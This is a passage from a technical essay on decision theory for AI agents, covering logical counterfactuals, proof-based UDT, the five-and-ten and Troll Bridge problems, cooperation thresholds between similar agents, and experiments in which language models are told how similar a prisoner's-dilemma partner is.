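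An agent might predict a stranger's behaviour by knowing its source code, knowing that it has a similar mind, or simulating or analysing it. The wiki article suggests it could even be enough to know that the stranger is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal. If refusing to cooperate were the best policy for one such agent, it would be best for the other too, and both would lose. Cheating at the last moment wouldn't help, because a capable partner would have predicted that too.

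This last reply depends on strong assumptions. An agent that helps gives up 1 and could gain 10, so helping is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that a partner exists and helps by more than 10 percentage points. A stranger with a one-in-a-million chance of existing can't meet that condition, and would have to offer over a million times what the agent gives up. Sceptics point out that there are vastly more possible strangers than any agent could examine. Some would want the opposite of what others want, much as rival gods undermine Pascal's wager.

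Even if a stranger certainly exists, an agent's choice can influence it only if the stranger predicts that particular agent and the prediction depends on what the agent decides. Otherwise the agent will receive the same help whether or not it gives any. A stranger that knows only what agents generally do is like Neal's impersonal predictor, and agents that refuse to help it do better. For the stranger's prediction to depend on the agent's decision, both would have to work through the same reasoning about whether to trade. Being good at pursuing goals doesn't guarantee that, since a very capable agent might follow causal decision theory.

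In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) thinks that the usual stories make the task look harder than it is. If two civilisations simulate each other, each simulation contains another simulation, endlessly. Critch proposes that they instead write arguments or proofs about each other, which can refer to one another and still finish. Critch also recommends focusing less on deals with single partners and more on norms that a great many civilisations could agree on, such as asking before crossing someone else's boundaries.

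A reviewer of the post agreed that abstract reasoning is a better model than simulation, but doubted that formal proofs are the right kind of reasoning, because searching for them is intractable and the known results hardly go beyond simple prisoner's dilemmas. The reviewer also wondered how anyone on Earth could know the norms, since most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason that humans have never come across. Broad norms reduce how much an agent must know about any one stranger, but they give the agent no reason to think that strangers will keep a norm because the agent keeps it.

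## What does "if my algorithm had chosen otherwise" mean?

An FDT or UDT agent facing its twin has to suppose that their shared algorithm returns "cooperate", and then that it returns "defect". The algorithm is deterministic, so one of these suppositions is mathematically false, like the claim that 6288 + 1048 = 7337. A supposition that a computation gives an output it doesn't give is called a logical counterfactual, and the agent can't compare its options without one.

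Ordinary counterfactuals are much easier to handle. To work out what would happen if a person smoked, Sjölander deletes the equation that determines whether they smoke and sets that variable to "smokes" in all the other equations. The causes of smoking, such as the person's genes, stay the same, and the result describes a world that could have existed. But a program's output follows from its code by arithmetic, and nobody knows which part of arithmetic to delete to change the output while leaving the rest intact.

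Leaving arithmetic intact doesn't work either, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz compares this reasoning to proofs in which mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime and derive an absurdity. An agent that reasoned this way about two-boxing, when its algorithm in fact one-boxes, could conclude that box B would be empty, that it would hold a million, and that it would hold a round square.

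Conditional probabilities fail in the same case. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A). An agent that knows it won't do A gives A a probability of zero, so the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined.

### Searching for proofs

One early approach was to use ordinary logic anyway and keep the agent from finding out too soon what it would do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, set out a version called proof-based UDT (a close relative goes by the name modal UDT). The agent has a description of its own program, A, and of its environment, E, which is a program that contains A and computes an outcome. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome *o*, it goes through its policies looking for a proof of the sentence

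A() = π → E() = *o*.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe programs and proofs. The agent adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof, or a default policy if it finds none.

Against its twin, the agent first looks for a policy that provably gets 3, and finds none. It then looks for one that provably gets 2. Because the two programs are the same, it can prove that if its output is "cooperate", its payoff is 2, so it cooperates. Nobody has to tell the agent where its twin is or how the two are related, because it works this out in the proof.

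Soares and Fallenstein offer this as a definition of the best policy, not as a program that anyone could run. It needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists. It also can't weigh risks, because it recognises a policy as good only if it can prove what the policy leads to.

The arrow in the sentence is a weak "if". "If *p* then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false, so every such sentence about an output the agent doesn't give is true, whatever *q* is. The agent can therefore meaningfully compare outputs only while it can't prove which ones it won't give.

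### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem shows how badly this reasoning can fail. An agent that wants only money can take $5 or $10. In the informal version in *5-and-10*, an entry on LessWrong's wiki, the agent supposes that it takes the $5, recalls that it always maximises money, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and takes the $5. A program can reach the same choice by valid steps, although this informal argument sounds absurd.

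*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives the example as two short programs that can refer to each other's code:

- The universe, U, returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5.
- The agent, A, spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "(A() = 5 → U() = *x*) and (A() = 10 → U() = *y*)", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

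The following argument challenges the apparent conclusion that the agent should find no such proof and take the $10. Let S be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)".

1. Suppose that S has a proof and that the agent finds it.
2. In S, *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of S starts from a falsehood and is true as well.
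5. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's own logic can establish this by inspecting the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
7. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, turns the "if" of step 5 into a proof. It holds for Peano arithmetic and similar systems. For any sentence P, if the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. Writing □P for "P is provable", this is

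□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, even a trustworthy system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because one might expect such a system to prove it for every P.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence, L, that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these two it can prove P. We are assuming that if P is provable, then P is true, so P is true. Therefore, if L is provable, then P, which is equivalent to L. We have now proved L, so L is provable, and therefore P is true.

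*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the conditions this argument requires and finds that standard logics of knowledge and belief meet them. Those logics become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and the paper proposes two replacements.

A real agent has limited time to search for proofs, but it still faces this problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which holds once the limit is large enough. This version also lets some programs prove that they will cooperate with each other.

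The agent's proof of S is a spurious proof. Every step is valid and S is true, so more thinking won't reveal an error. But the proof makes taking the $10 look bad only because the agent isn't going to take it, and the agent isn't going to take it because of the proof. People have absurd thoughts of this kind too, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but theirs are about the worse option, so they do no harm.

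### Repairs and their limits

The agent above is somewhat contrived, since it takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. A less contrived agent would look for any proof of what both acts lead to, then take the better act. If it tries short proofs first, it quickly proves that taking $5 yields 5 and taking $10 yields 10, and it correctly takes the $10.

But short proofs can be spurious too. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate search program and checks them before acting. The search program supplies only valid proofs, but it can still lead the agent to take 5 instead of 10. Slepnev then adds a long calculation to the branch of the universe that pays 10. A non-spurious proof has to work through the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and may be much shorter. If the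 long branch pays 0 instead, the agent may make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

A stronger repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take an act immediately takes it. If the agent's logic is consistent, it can therefore never prove that it won't take an act, which rules out the spurious proof. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has a similar protection. If it could prove that it wouldn't adopt some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome on the list, and it would adopt that policy unless it first found another policy with the same outcome.

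This protection works only when the algorithm evaluates itself. Suppose it instead evaluates a program that always returns "Low", where High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The program provably never returns "Medium", so the sentence "if it returns Medium, the payoff is 3" is provable, and the algorithm may name Medium as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein take this as a sign that the question itself may be unclear. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose High.

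No agent can be sure that its hardware will work. People often offer this uncertainty as a solution, but it makes the conditional probabilities well defined without making them sensible. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects that going right would mean it was insane, with many other bad consequences, so it goes left, which is a mistake if that is its only reason.

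Another option is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns what each act leads to. But an unpredictable act can have different results from the same act done as a policy. Suppose an agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An occasional random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. An agent that learned from this to steal as a policy wouldn't get the job, because the interviewer would foresee the thefts.

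Partly because of such difficulties, recent work has moved away from proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their own properties over time. They turn to versions of UDT that maximise expected utility because Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that must prove things about their actions. However, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds that the five-and-ten problem returns for logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

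### Intervening, conditioning, or being another kind of agent

An FDT agent represents the output of its algorithm as an extra node in a causal graph and intervenes on that node. In the twins' case, arrows run from this node to both acts and from the acts to the payoffs, so setting the node to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate. The agent never derives a contradiction, because the graph leaves out the arithmetic that would produce one.

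The difficulty is in drawing the graph. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent that starts from a detailed physical description of the world can recognise that its opponent runs the same algorithm, especially if someone wrote the opponent's program in another language or disguised it. The agent also needs to account for opponents that aren't exact copies. Suppose an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the twins' payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. It gets this result only if the graph contains an arrow from its algorithm to the opponent, along with a random influence. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general rule for adding such arrows, particularly for algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it.

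Schwarz adds two objections. First, when an agent supposes that its algorithm had a different output, it presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms entail that the supposition is false, so the agent's probabilities no longer obey the ordinary rules. Second, it is unclear what else changes under the supposition, such as what FDT recommends in other problems. If those recommendations change too, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes logical counterfactuals as "not yet mathematically well-defined", and proposes a framework for interacting agents that does without them.

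Dai favoured conditioning over intervening. An agent can condition on its own output because it is uncertain about it until it has finished deciding, much as a person can be uncertain about a distant digit of pi. This is logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that follow from what one already knows but hasn't yet computed. The two readings differ in a single term:

- Intervening: choose the π that maximises Σₒ P(*o* | do(A() = π)) · U(*o*).
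- Conditioning: choose the π that maximises Σₒ P(*o* | A() = π) · U(*o*).

Here *o* ranges over outcomes, and "do" marks an intervention. In Sjölander's model of the smoking lesion, conditioning on smoking averages over the people who do smoke, who are more likely to have the lesion, while intervening averages over everyone as if they all smoked.

Conditioning doesn't need a graph, and it can capture a correlation with an inexact copy even when there is no shared node to set. But it inherits EDT's problems. The agent's probabilities have to reflect a lot of logic, or it won't know that its twin's output matches its own. If they reflect too much, the agent will know its own output, and conditioning on any other output will again give 0/0. Like the agent with the cosmic ray, it may also mistake the circumstances that would lead it to choose an act for consequences of that act.

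Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in the present problem. Such agents are possible, even if they don't follow FDT, so supposing this doesn't contradict mathematics. Schwarz offers this as a friendlier formulation of FDT, though he rejects its advice either way. The formulation would also seem to avoid the problem in his Procreation case, since supposing that I am the kind of person who stays childless doesn't change how my father reasoned.

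The proposal still needs a rule about what to hold fixed. An agent that supposes it is a cooperator can hold fixed that its twin is an exact copy, and then the twin cooperates too. Or it can hold fixed the program its twin actually runs, and then the twin may defect. Schwarz doesn't choose between these, and whether the agent should cooperate depends on the choice.

Jessica Taylor worked out a related idea, "policy-dependent source code", in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020). A robot reads that its source code is program A and then takes act X. Taylor argues that if it had taken act Y instead, its code would have been a different program, so it would never have read that its code was A. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem relies on the fact that program A returns 5. Taylor's approach blocks this proof because an agent that supposes it takes the $10 also supposes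 that it isn't running A.

Demski objects in the comments that a world in which the agent runs different code could be very different in other ways. For example, an agent may have learned over many rounds that going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. A world in which its code makes it go right might be one where this game hardly ever comes up and going right pays 100. The agent might then go right because of the payoff in a world it doesn't live in. Taylor replies that the alternative is even stranger, because it has the agent suppose that a program built to maximise its payoff picks the worse option.

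### Troll Bridge

All three readings can give the right answer in the twins' case, but they give different answers to a problem Demski describes in *Troll Bridge*. Demski credits the underlying results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the basic version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, getting blown up −10, and staying put 0.

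The agent uses Peano arithmetic to look for proofs of what each act leads to, and takes the act with the highest utility it can prove. If it proves nothing useful, it doesn't cross. Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the agent could cross and get 10. It doesn't, because of the following argument. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

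1. Suppose that C is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Given its code, the agent must have proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
4. Together with C, this means that crossing leads to two different utilities, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. It then also proves, vacuously, that crossing yields 10. The agent's code makes it cross whenever it has a proof of that, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does cross.
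6. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
7. So if C is provable, then crossing leads to −10, which means that C is true.
8. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

The agent finds the proof of C, proves that staying put is worth 0, and stays put. Demski's write-up of this version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, and a commenter pointed out that this step isn't valid in general. The order of steps given here, which Demski uses for a later variant, avoids the problem.

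Staying put is excusable for this agent. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Demski is bothered that the agent is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion, rather than merely unsure about the bridge, as though stepping onto it could make arithmetic inconsistent.

A version with probabilities leads to a worse choice. This agent takes the act with the higher expected utility, conditional on taking it, except that it crosses if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. That exception is the chicken rule again, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of it. If *p* is the chance of an explosion, crossing is worth 10 − 20*p*, so an agent that put *p* at 1% should expect 9.8 and cross. But if the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10, it could then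 cross only because of the chicken rule, so crossing would blow up the bridge. The statement would therefore be true if it were provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent becomes certain that crossing leads to an explosion, whatever it believed beforehand, and it would refuse to cross even if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001.

An agent that conditions on its act therefore doesn't cross, provided that it fully believes the proofs it finds. An agent that intervenes on its output can cross, because the consistency of arithmetic doesn't depend on the agent's choice in the natural graph, so setting the output to "cross" doesn't affect the troll's trigger.

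Schwarz doesn't discuss the case, and it's unclear what his proposal implies about it. An agent might cross because the odds are good or because its logic is broken, and supposing that one is "the kind of agent who crosses" doesn't specify which. Taylor acknowledges a similar problem with policy-dependent source code. If the agent imagines a version of itself with a special exception that makes it cross, the troll could fairly count that as a dumb reason.

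### Why there is no agreed lesson

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, an agent avoids a good act because it would be a sign of a flaw in the agent, even though avoiding the act wouldn't fix any flaw. Demski compares this to a chess player who sees that exposing her queen forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only bad players expose their queens and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so she plays something else. She has judged the move as evidence about her skill before working out its consequences.

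Several commenters defend the agent. As one describes its reasoning, if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so it had better not cross. Anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. Another commenter agrees that an onlooker should predict this but thinks the agent shouldn't use the prediction when deciding. In the discussion, Demski came to see the proof-based agent as possibly sane, but not the probabilistic one, which can take a calculated risk and whose only reason for thinking that crossing is dumb is the circular proof. Some defenders of proof-based theories reply that the agent does control whether arithmetic is consistent here, and that the problem is unfair.

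The obvious fix is to drop the chicken rule, since every version of the argument relies on some form of it, but this would remove the protection against spurious proofs, which are far more common than trolls. Demski also considers the possibility that the problem is too hard and that no agent using a reasonable decision theory will cross the bridge.

Troll Bridge is a strong reason not to condition on acts, but there is also a strong reason not to switch to interventions. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that if an agent's expectations under a supposed act differ from its expectations conditional on that act, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose.

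Demski proposes letting the two kinds of expectation agree in practice without computing one from the other. Suppose that both expectations for crossing are 10, perhaps because the agent has crossed many similar bridges. If the agent then proved that crossing leads to −10, as the troll argument supposes, its conditional expectation would fall, but the expectation it acts on could stay at 10, so it would cross anyway and arrive safely. A proof of disaster would no longer bring about the disaster, so Löb's theorem would not apply and no such proof would exist. The two expectations would then never differ, and nobody could exploit the agent with bets. Demski had not yet constructed a theory that guarantees this agreement.

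## How alike must two agents be for their choices to move together?

Exact copies are rare outside thought experiments. Two people with the same training often but don't always agree, and the same is true of two programs built from the same model but given different instructions. An evidential agent can still have reason to cooperate with such a partner if their choices match reliably enough.

### The three-quarters threshold

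Suppose that the partner does the same as the agent with probability *p*, whichever act the agent chooses. With the twins' payoffs, cooperating brings 2 if the partner matches and 0 if it doesn't, so it is worth 2*p*. Defecting brings 1 if the partner matches and 3 if it doesn't, so it is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3 = 3 − 2*p*.

Cooperating is better when 2*p* > 3 − 2*p*, that is, when *p* is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4, both acts are worth 1.5. A partner that matches 70% of the time isn't reliable enough, since cooperating is then worth 1.4 and defecting 1.6.

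The words "whichever act the agent chooses" matter, because the calculation really uses two probabilities. Let *c* be the probability that the partner cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *d* the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2*c* and defecting is worth 3*d* + (1 − *d*) = 1 + 2*d*, so cooperating is better when

*c* − *d* > 1/2.

Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, and the partner's cooperation raises it by 2. Cooperating is therefore better only if the partner's chance of cooperating is more than 50 percentage points higher when the agent cooperates (*c*) than when it defects (*d*). If the partner matches the agent's choice with the same probability *p* in both cases, *c* is *p* and *d* is 1 − *p*, so *p* must again exceed 3/4.

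A match rate observed in the past can be well above 3/4 even when *c* − *d* is zero. Two strangers who each independently defect nine times in ten match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, but neither one's choice is evidence about the other's.

| Partner | *c* | *d* | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Matches 80% of the time, whatever the agent does | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
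| Copies the agent 60% of the time, otherwise defects | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Stranger who defects 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A long record of agreement may also fail to carry over to the case where an agent wants to rely on it, if the record comes from different kinds of problems. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, imagine agents that know only that they gave the same responses 95% of the time in extensive outside tests, and find it unclear how such agents should act. Two good students agree on most exam questions because the questions have right answers, however differently the students think. Likewise, a CDT agent and an EDT agent make the same choice in nearly every everyday problem but choose differently in the prisoner's dilemma.

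### Is logical causation brittle?

The theories disagree about how to calculate *c* and *d*. A CDT agent always sets them equal. For exact twins, conditioning on one's output and intervening on it both give *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.

Some supporters of the evidential reading argue that the two readings have different implications as soon as the agents differ at all. No physical agent can run UDT in full, because it would have to compare every possible policy across every world it considers possible. One agent might estimate expected utilities from a random sample of worlds, while another uses rules of thumb when planning gets too hard. Both are trying to do what UDT recommends, but their programs sometimes give different outputs, so they compute different functions.

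In an FDT-style causal graph, each agent's function then gets its own node. Ideal UDT, which both agents are imitating, has an arrow to each node, but neither node has an arrow to the other. Setting one agent's output to "cooperate" therefore doesn't change the other's output, just as taking up smoking doesn't change the lesion. The intervening agent finds that *c* − *d* is zero and defects, and so does its partner.

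An agent that conditions on its own act can reason back up the graph to what ideal UDT recommends, and from there to what its partner will do. Suppose each agent follows the ideal's recommendation 90% of the time, makes its mistakes independently, and initially considers the two recommendations equally likely. If the agent cooperates, the ideal probably recommends cooperating, so the partner probably cooperates too. The probability that the partner cooperates is *c* = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if the agent cooperates and *d* = 0.18 if it defects. The expected payoff is therefore 1.64 for cooperating and 1.36 for defecting. If each agent follows the ideal with probability *a*, then *c* − *d* is (2*a* − 1)², and cooperating has the higher expected payoff once *a* is above about 85%. The correlation fades gradually as the approximations get worse, whereas the logical influence vanishes as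 soon as the programs differ at all.

An agent that intervenes could allow for the chance that its partner runs exactly the same approximation. Its choice then sets the partner's output if the programs match and has no effect on it otherwise, so *c* − *d* equals the chance of an exact match. That chance would have to be above one half, which seems unlikely because there are endlessly many ways to approximate a theory.

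Two agents may not need to share their whole decision procedure for their choices to move together. Both may solve simple problems exactly as updateless decision theory would and take shortcuts only on hard ones. They would then compute the same function on simple problems, so intervening on that function would affect both agents' choices. This works for a prisoner's dilemma stated as four payoffs, which is a simple problem. But an agent in a real dilemma also has to work out who its partner is and how the two are related, which isn't simple, and the agents may draw the line between simple and hard problems in different places.

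Some ways of approximating UDT may be so natural that different agents would settle on them independently, much as strangers who have to meet in an unfamiliar city might both go to the main station. This convergence would also raise the correlation between the agents' choices, so it would help agents that condition too. For agents that intervene, the convergence has to be exact. Agents with unequal computing power have a reason not to converge, because the more powerful one would have to give up accuracy that its extra computing power makes possible.

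An agent could also intervene on ideal UDT instead of on its own approximation. Knowing that its partner is trying to follow ideal UDT, it supposes that ideal UDT outputs cooperation and works out what the partner would do. If the partner follows the ideal with probability *a*, cooperating is the better choice when *a* is above 3/4. But the agent doesn't run ideal UDT, and it is unclear what justifies supposing that it sets the output of a function it only approximates.

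The brittleness argument is a serious problem for FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, since agents will meet near-copies far more often than exact ones. It is weaker as a case for the evidential reading, because it assumes that an agent should cooperate with a merely similar partner, which a causal theorist denies. Intervening also seems to give the better answer in Troll Bridge. Conditioning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In the example, both agents work down from the same ideal. If two developers instead give their agents different basic principles and let them improve on their own, the agents may end up with little correlation for either reading to use.

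### Whose correlation is it?

The 82% in the example is correct only for an agent that doesn't know what ideal UDT recommends. If the agent works out that the recommendation is "cooperate", the probability that its partner cooperates is 0.9 whether or not the agent does, so *c* and *d* are equal. The recommendation screens off each agent's act from the other's. Oddly, an agent that conditions on everything it knows would then defect, even though it has learned that the theory it is trying to follow recommends cooperating. An onlooker who hasn't worked out the recommendation still sees a strong correlation between the two agents' acts.

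The correlation disappears for someone with enough computing power to run both programs to the end. She would know both outputs, so she could learn nothing more about one from the other. The correlation between two fixed programs therefore describes somebody's uncertainty about them as much as it describes the programs.

Defenders of FDT can point out that drawing its graphs also involves choices. People add a node for a program's output so that they can reason about the program without modelling its inner workings, and different people may reasonably draw different nodes. If a modeller draws one node for "what agents of this kind do here", two near-copies both depend on it, but this shared dependence disappears if each program gets its own node. This somewhat weakens the brittleness argument, because an FDT agent need not draw its graph in the finest possible detail. However, it also makes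 an agent's influence over its partner depend partly on how someone has chosen to describe the two of them, which is much harder to accept for an influence than for a correlation.

Dai has raised a further problem about agents that can't inspect themselves. A UDT agent has its own source code, so it can treat whether another program's output is logically tied to its own as a well-defined mathematical problem, though it may be a very hard one. People lack this access to their own reasoning. Someone who wonders whether a stranger thinks as she does can't state the question mathematically, and has only introspection and the stranger's behaviour to go on. Her value for *p* is a guess about psychology, and UDT has no rule for making it.

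### Treating one's own act as evidence

An agent without access to another agent's source code can instead learn from experience how similar they are. In the framework of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an ordinary, "decoupled" agent has beliefs about its environment, including other agents, and updates them on what it observes. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole "universes", which are complete hypotheses about how the agent and everything else behave. It can therefore learn about the world from its own actions as well as from its observations.

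Suppose such an agent is playing a repeated game and is considering an act, *a*. It first gives more weight to the universes in which it was likely to do *a*. Then it predicts the other player's next act by averaging over the universes with their new weights:

P(other's act | history, *a*) = Σ_λ *w*(λ | history, *a*) · P_λ(other's act | history).

Here λ ranges over universes, *w* is the weight the agent gives each one, and P_λ is the prediction under that universe. The act *a* doesn't appear in P_λ. Within each universe, the two players choose independently given the history, so neither act causes the other. The acts are linked only through the change in the weights.

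Suppose an agent and its partner are each either a cooperator or a defector, which gives four possible universes. The agent assigns 45% to both being cooperators, 45% to both being defectors, and 5% to each mixed case. When it considers cooperating, it rules out the universes in which it is a defector, so the probability that its partner cooperates is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. When it considers defecting, that probability is 0.1. Cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2, so it cooperates. An agent that instead starts by assigning 25% to each universe gives its partner a 50% chance of cooperating whatever it does itself. It defects, because defecting is worth 2 and cooperating 1.

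Neither agent has observed anything yet, so they disagree only because of their priors. The framework uses mutual information to measure how closely a prior ties the agent's own policy to the rest of the world. This is how much you learn about one, on average, from knowing the other. It is about 0.53 bits for the prior of 45% and 5%, and zero for the even prior. An embedded agent whose prior has no such ties behaves just like a decoupled agent.

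*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* justifies the ties by Occam's razor. Two agents that share part of their design take less information to describe than two unrelated ones, so a prior that favours short descriptions will favour universes with similar agents. The paper proves that the mutual information is always positive under an idealised prior over all computable universes. This is a good reason to expect some correlation between agents, but it could still be far too small to raise *c* − *d* above one half in a particular game.

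The framework's evidential reasoning is a design choice. An embedded agent could instead treat its acts as interventions and update its beliefs about universes only on observations, and would then defect against its twin. The paper gives two reasons for conditioning on acts: it opens up new ways to cooperate, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. A causal theorist can accept both reasons and still say that the agent reasons badly.

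The framework also changes what counts as stable play. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Twins who both cooperate aren't in a Nash equilibrium, because either would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting alone. In an embedded equilibrium, a player that considers switching accounts for how similar the others are to it, so it expects their acts to change along with its own. A twin that considers defecting expects to get 1 instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is stable.

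In the subjective version of this equilibrium, each player makes the best choice given its beliefs about the similarities, and nothing that happens in the game contradicts those beliefs. In repeated games, embedded agents provably get as close as you like to this subjective version, given enough time, if each agent's prior gives some weight to the universe it lives in. They approach the other version, which uses the true similarities, only under further conditions.

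An agent that always cooperates never sees what happens when it defects, so its beliefs about defecting can be false even if nothing it observes contradicts them. For example, it may believe that its partner would have defected too, when the partner would have cooperated regardless. Even the version that uses the true similarities requires all the players to use the same method to evaluate actions they don't take. According to a footnote in the paper, ordinary game theory also relies on such a method, since it assumes that the other players' policies stay fixed.

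### Telling language models how similar they are

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems reason like this. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents that plan ahead consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. They explain this by embedded equilibrium, in which each agent infers from behaviour whether its partner is similar. But an agent that can see a history of play can also learn other things from it, such as how its partner tends to act.

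Kundu and colleagues separated similarity from the rest of that information by describing it to models only as a percentage. They told nine language models to maximise their own points in a single prisoner's dilemma with the twins' payoffs. They also told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and that the other agent could see the same information. The prompt defined similarity as "how similar you and the other agent reason and come to conclusions". Each model answered ten times at each level. An earlier prompt had given the percentage without a definition, but some models took it to mean a general likeness, others a correlation between answers, and others the chance that both agents were drawing from the same distribution.

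When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout, cooperating gradually more often as the score rose.

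To explain the switch, Kundu and colleagues propose a model of choice in which, if the agent changes its act, a similar partner makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise does what it was already going to do. In this model *c* − *d* equals *b*, so cooperating is the better choice when *b* is above one half. The threshold of 3/4 applies to a partner that does the opposite of the agent whenever it doesn't match. Most of the models' written reasoning assumed that a partner that didn't match would defect, but some answers assumed it would do the opposite. At 80%, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which are the values in the table above for a partner that does the opposite.

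The models' behaviour followed the payoffs fairly closely. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as expected, because it leaves the threshold unchanged. When a partner's cooperation was worth 5 or 10 instead of 2, the threshold in the formal model fell to 20% or 10%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma nearly always cooperated above a point somewhere between 10% and 30%. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply at about 50%.

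Other changes had effects the calculation can't explain. When the prompt described the same score as a difference instead of a similarity, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. In a three-player game with a threshold of 50%, Claude also stopped cooperating, while DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time.

### Causal and evidential reasoning in the answers

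The researchers used another language model to sort the written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was a prominent justification for every model at every level of similarity, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent, so kindness doesn't seem to explain the cooperation. Hofstadter-style reasoning from symmetry became more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers.

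GPT-5.4 mini reasoned causally. At 100% similarity, it wrote that defecting is better whatever the partner does and that, since both players reason the same way, both will defect. It used the similarity to predict its partner but not to compare its own options. Other models calculated each act's expected payoff given the correlation. The same model could reason either way. At 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 defected in one answer because defecting was dominant and cooperated in another because cooperating had a higher expected payoff. At exactly 50%, where Kimi K2.6 found the two acts equally good, it cooperated once because mutual cooperation was within reach and defected once because defecting was safer. Although these models can all apply a decision theory, it would be misleading to say that they have one.

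### Where the similarity score comes from

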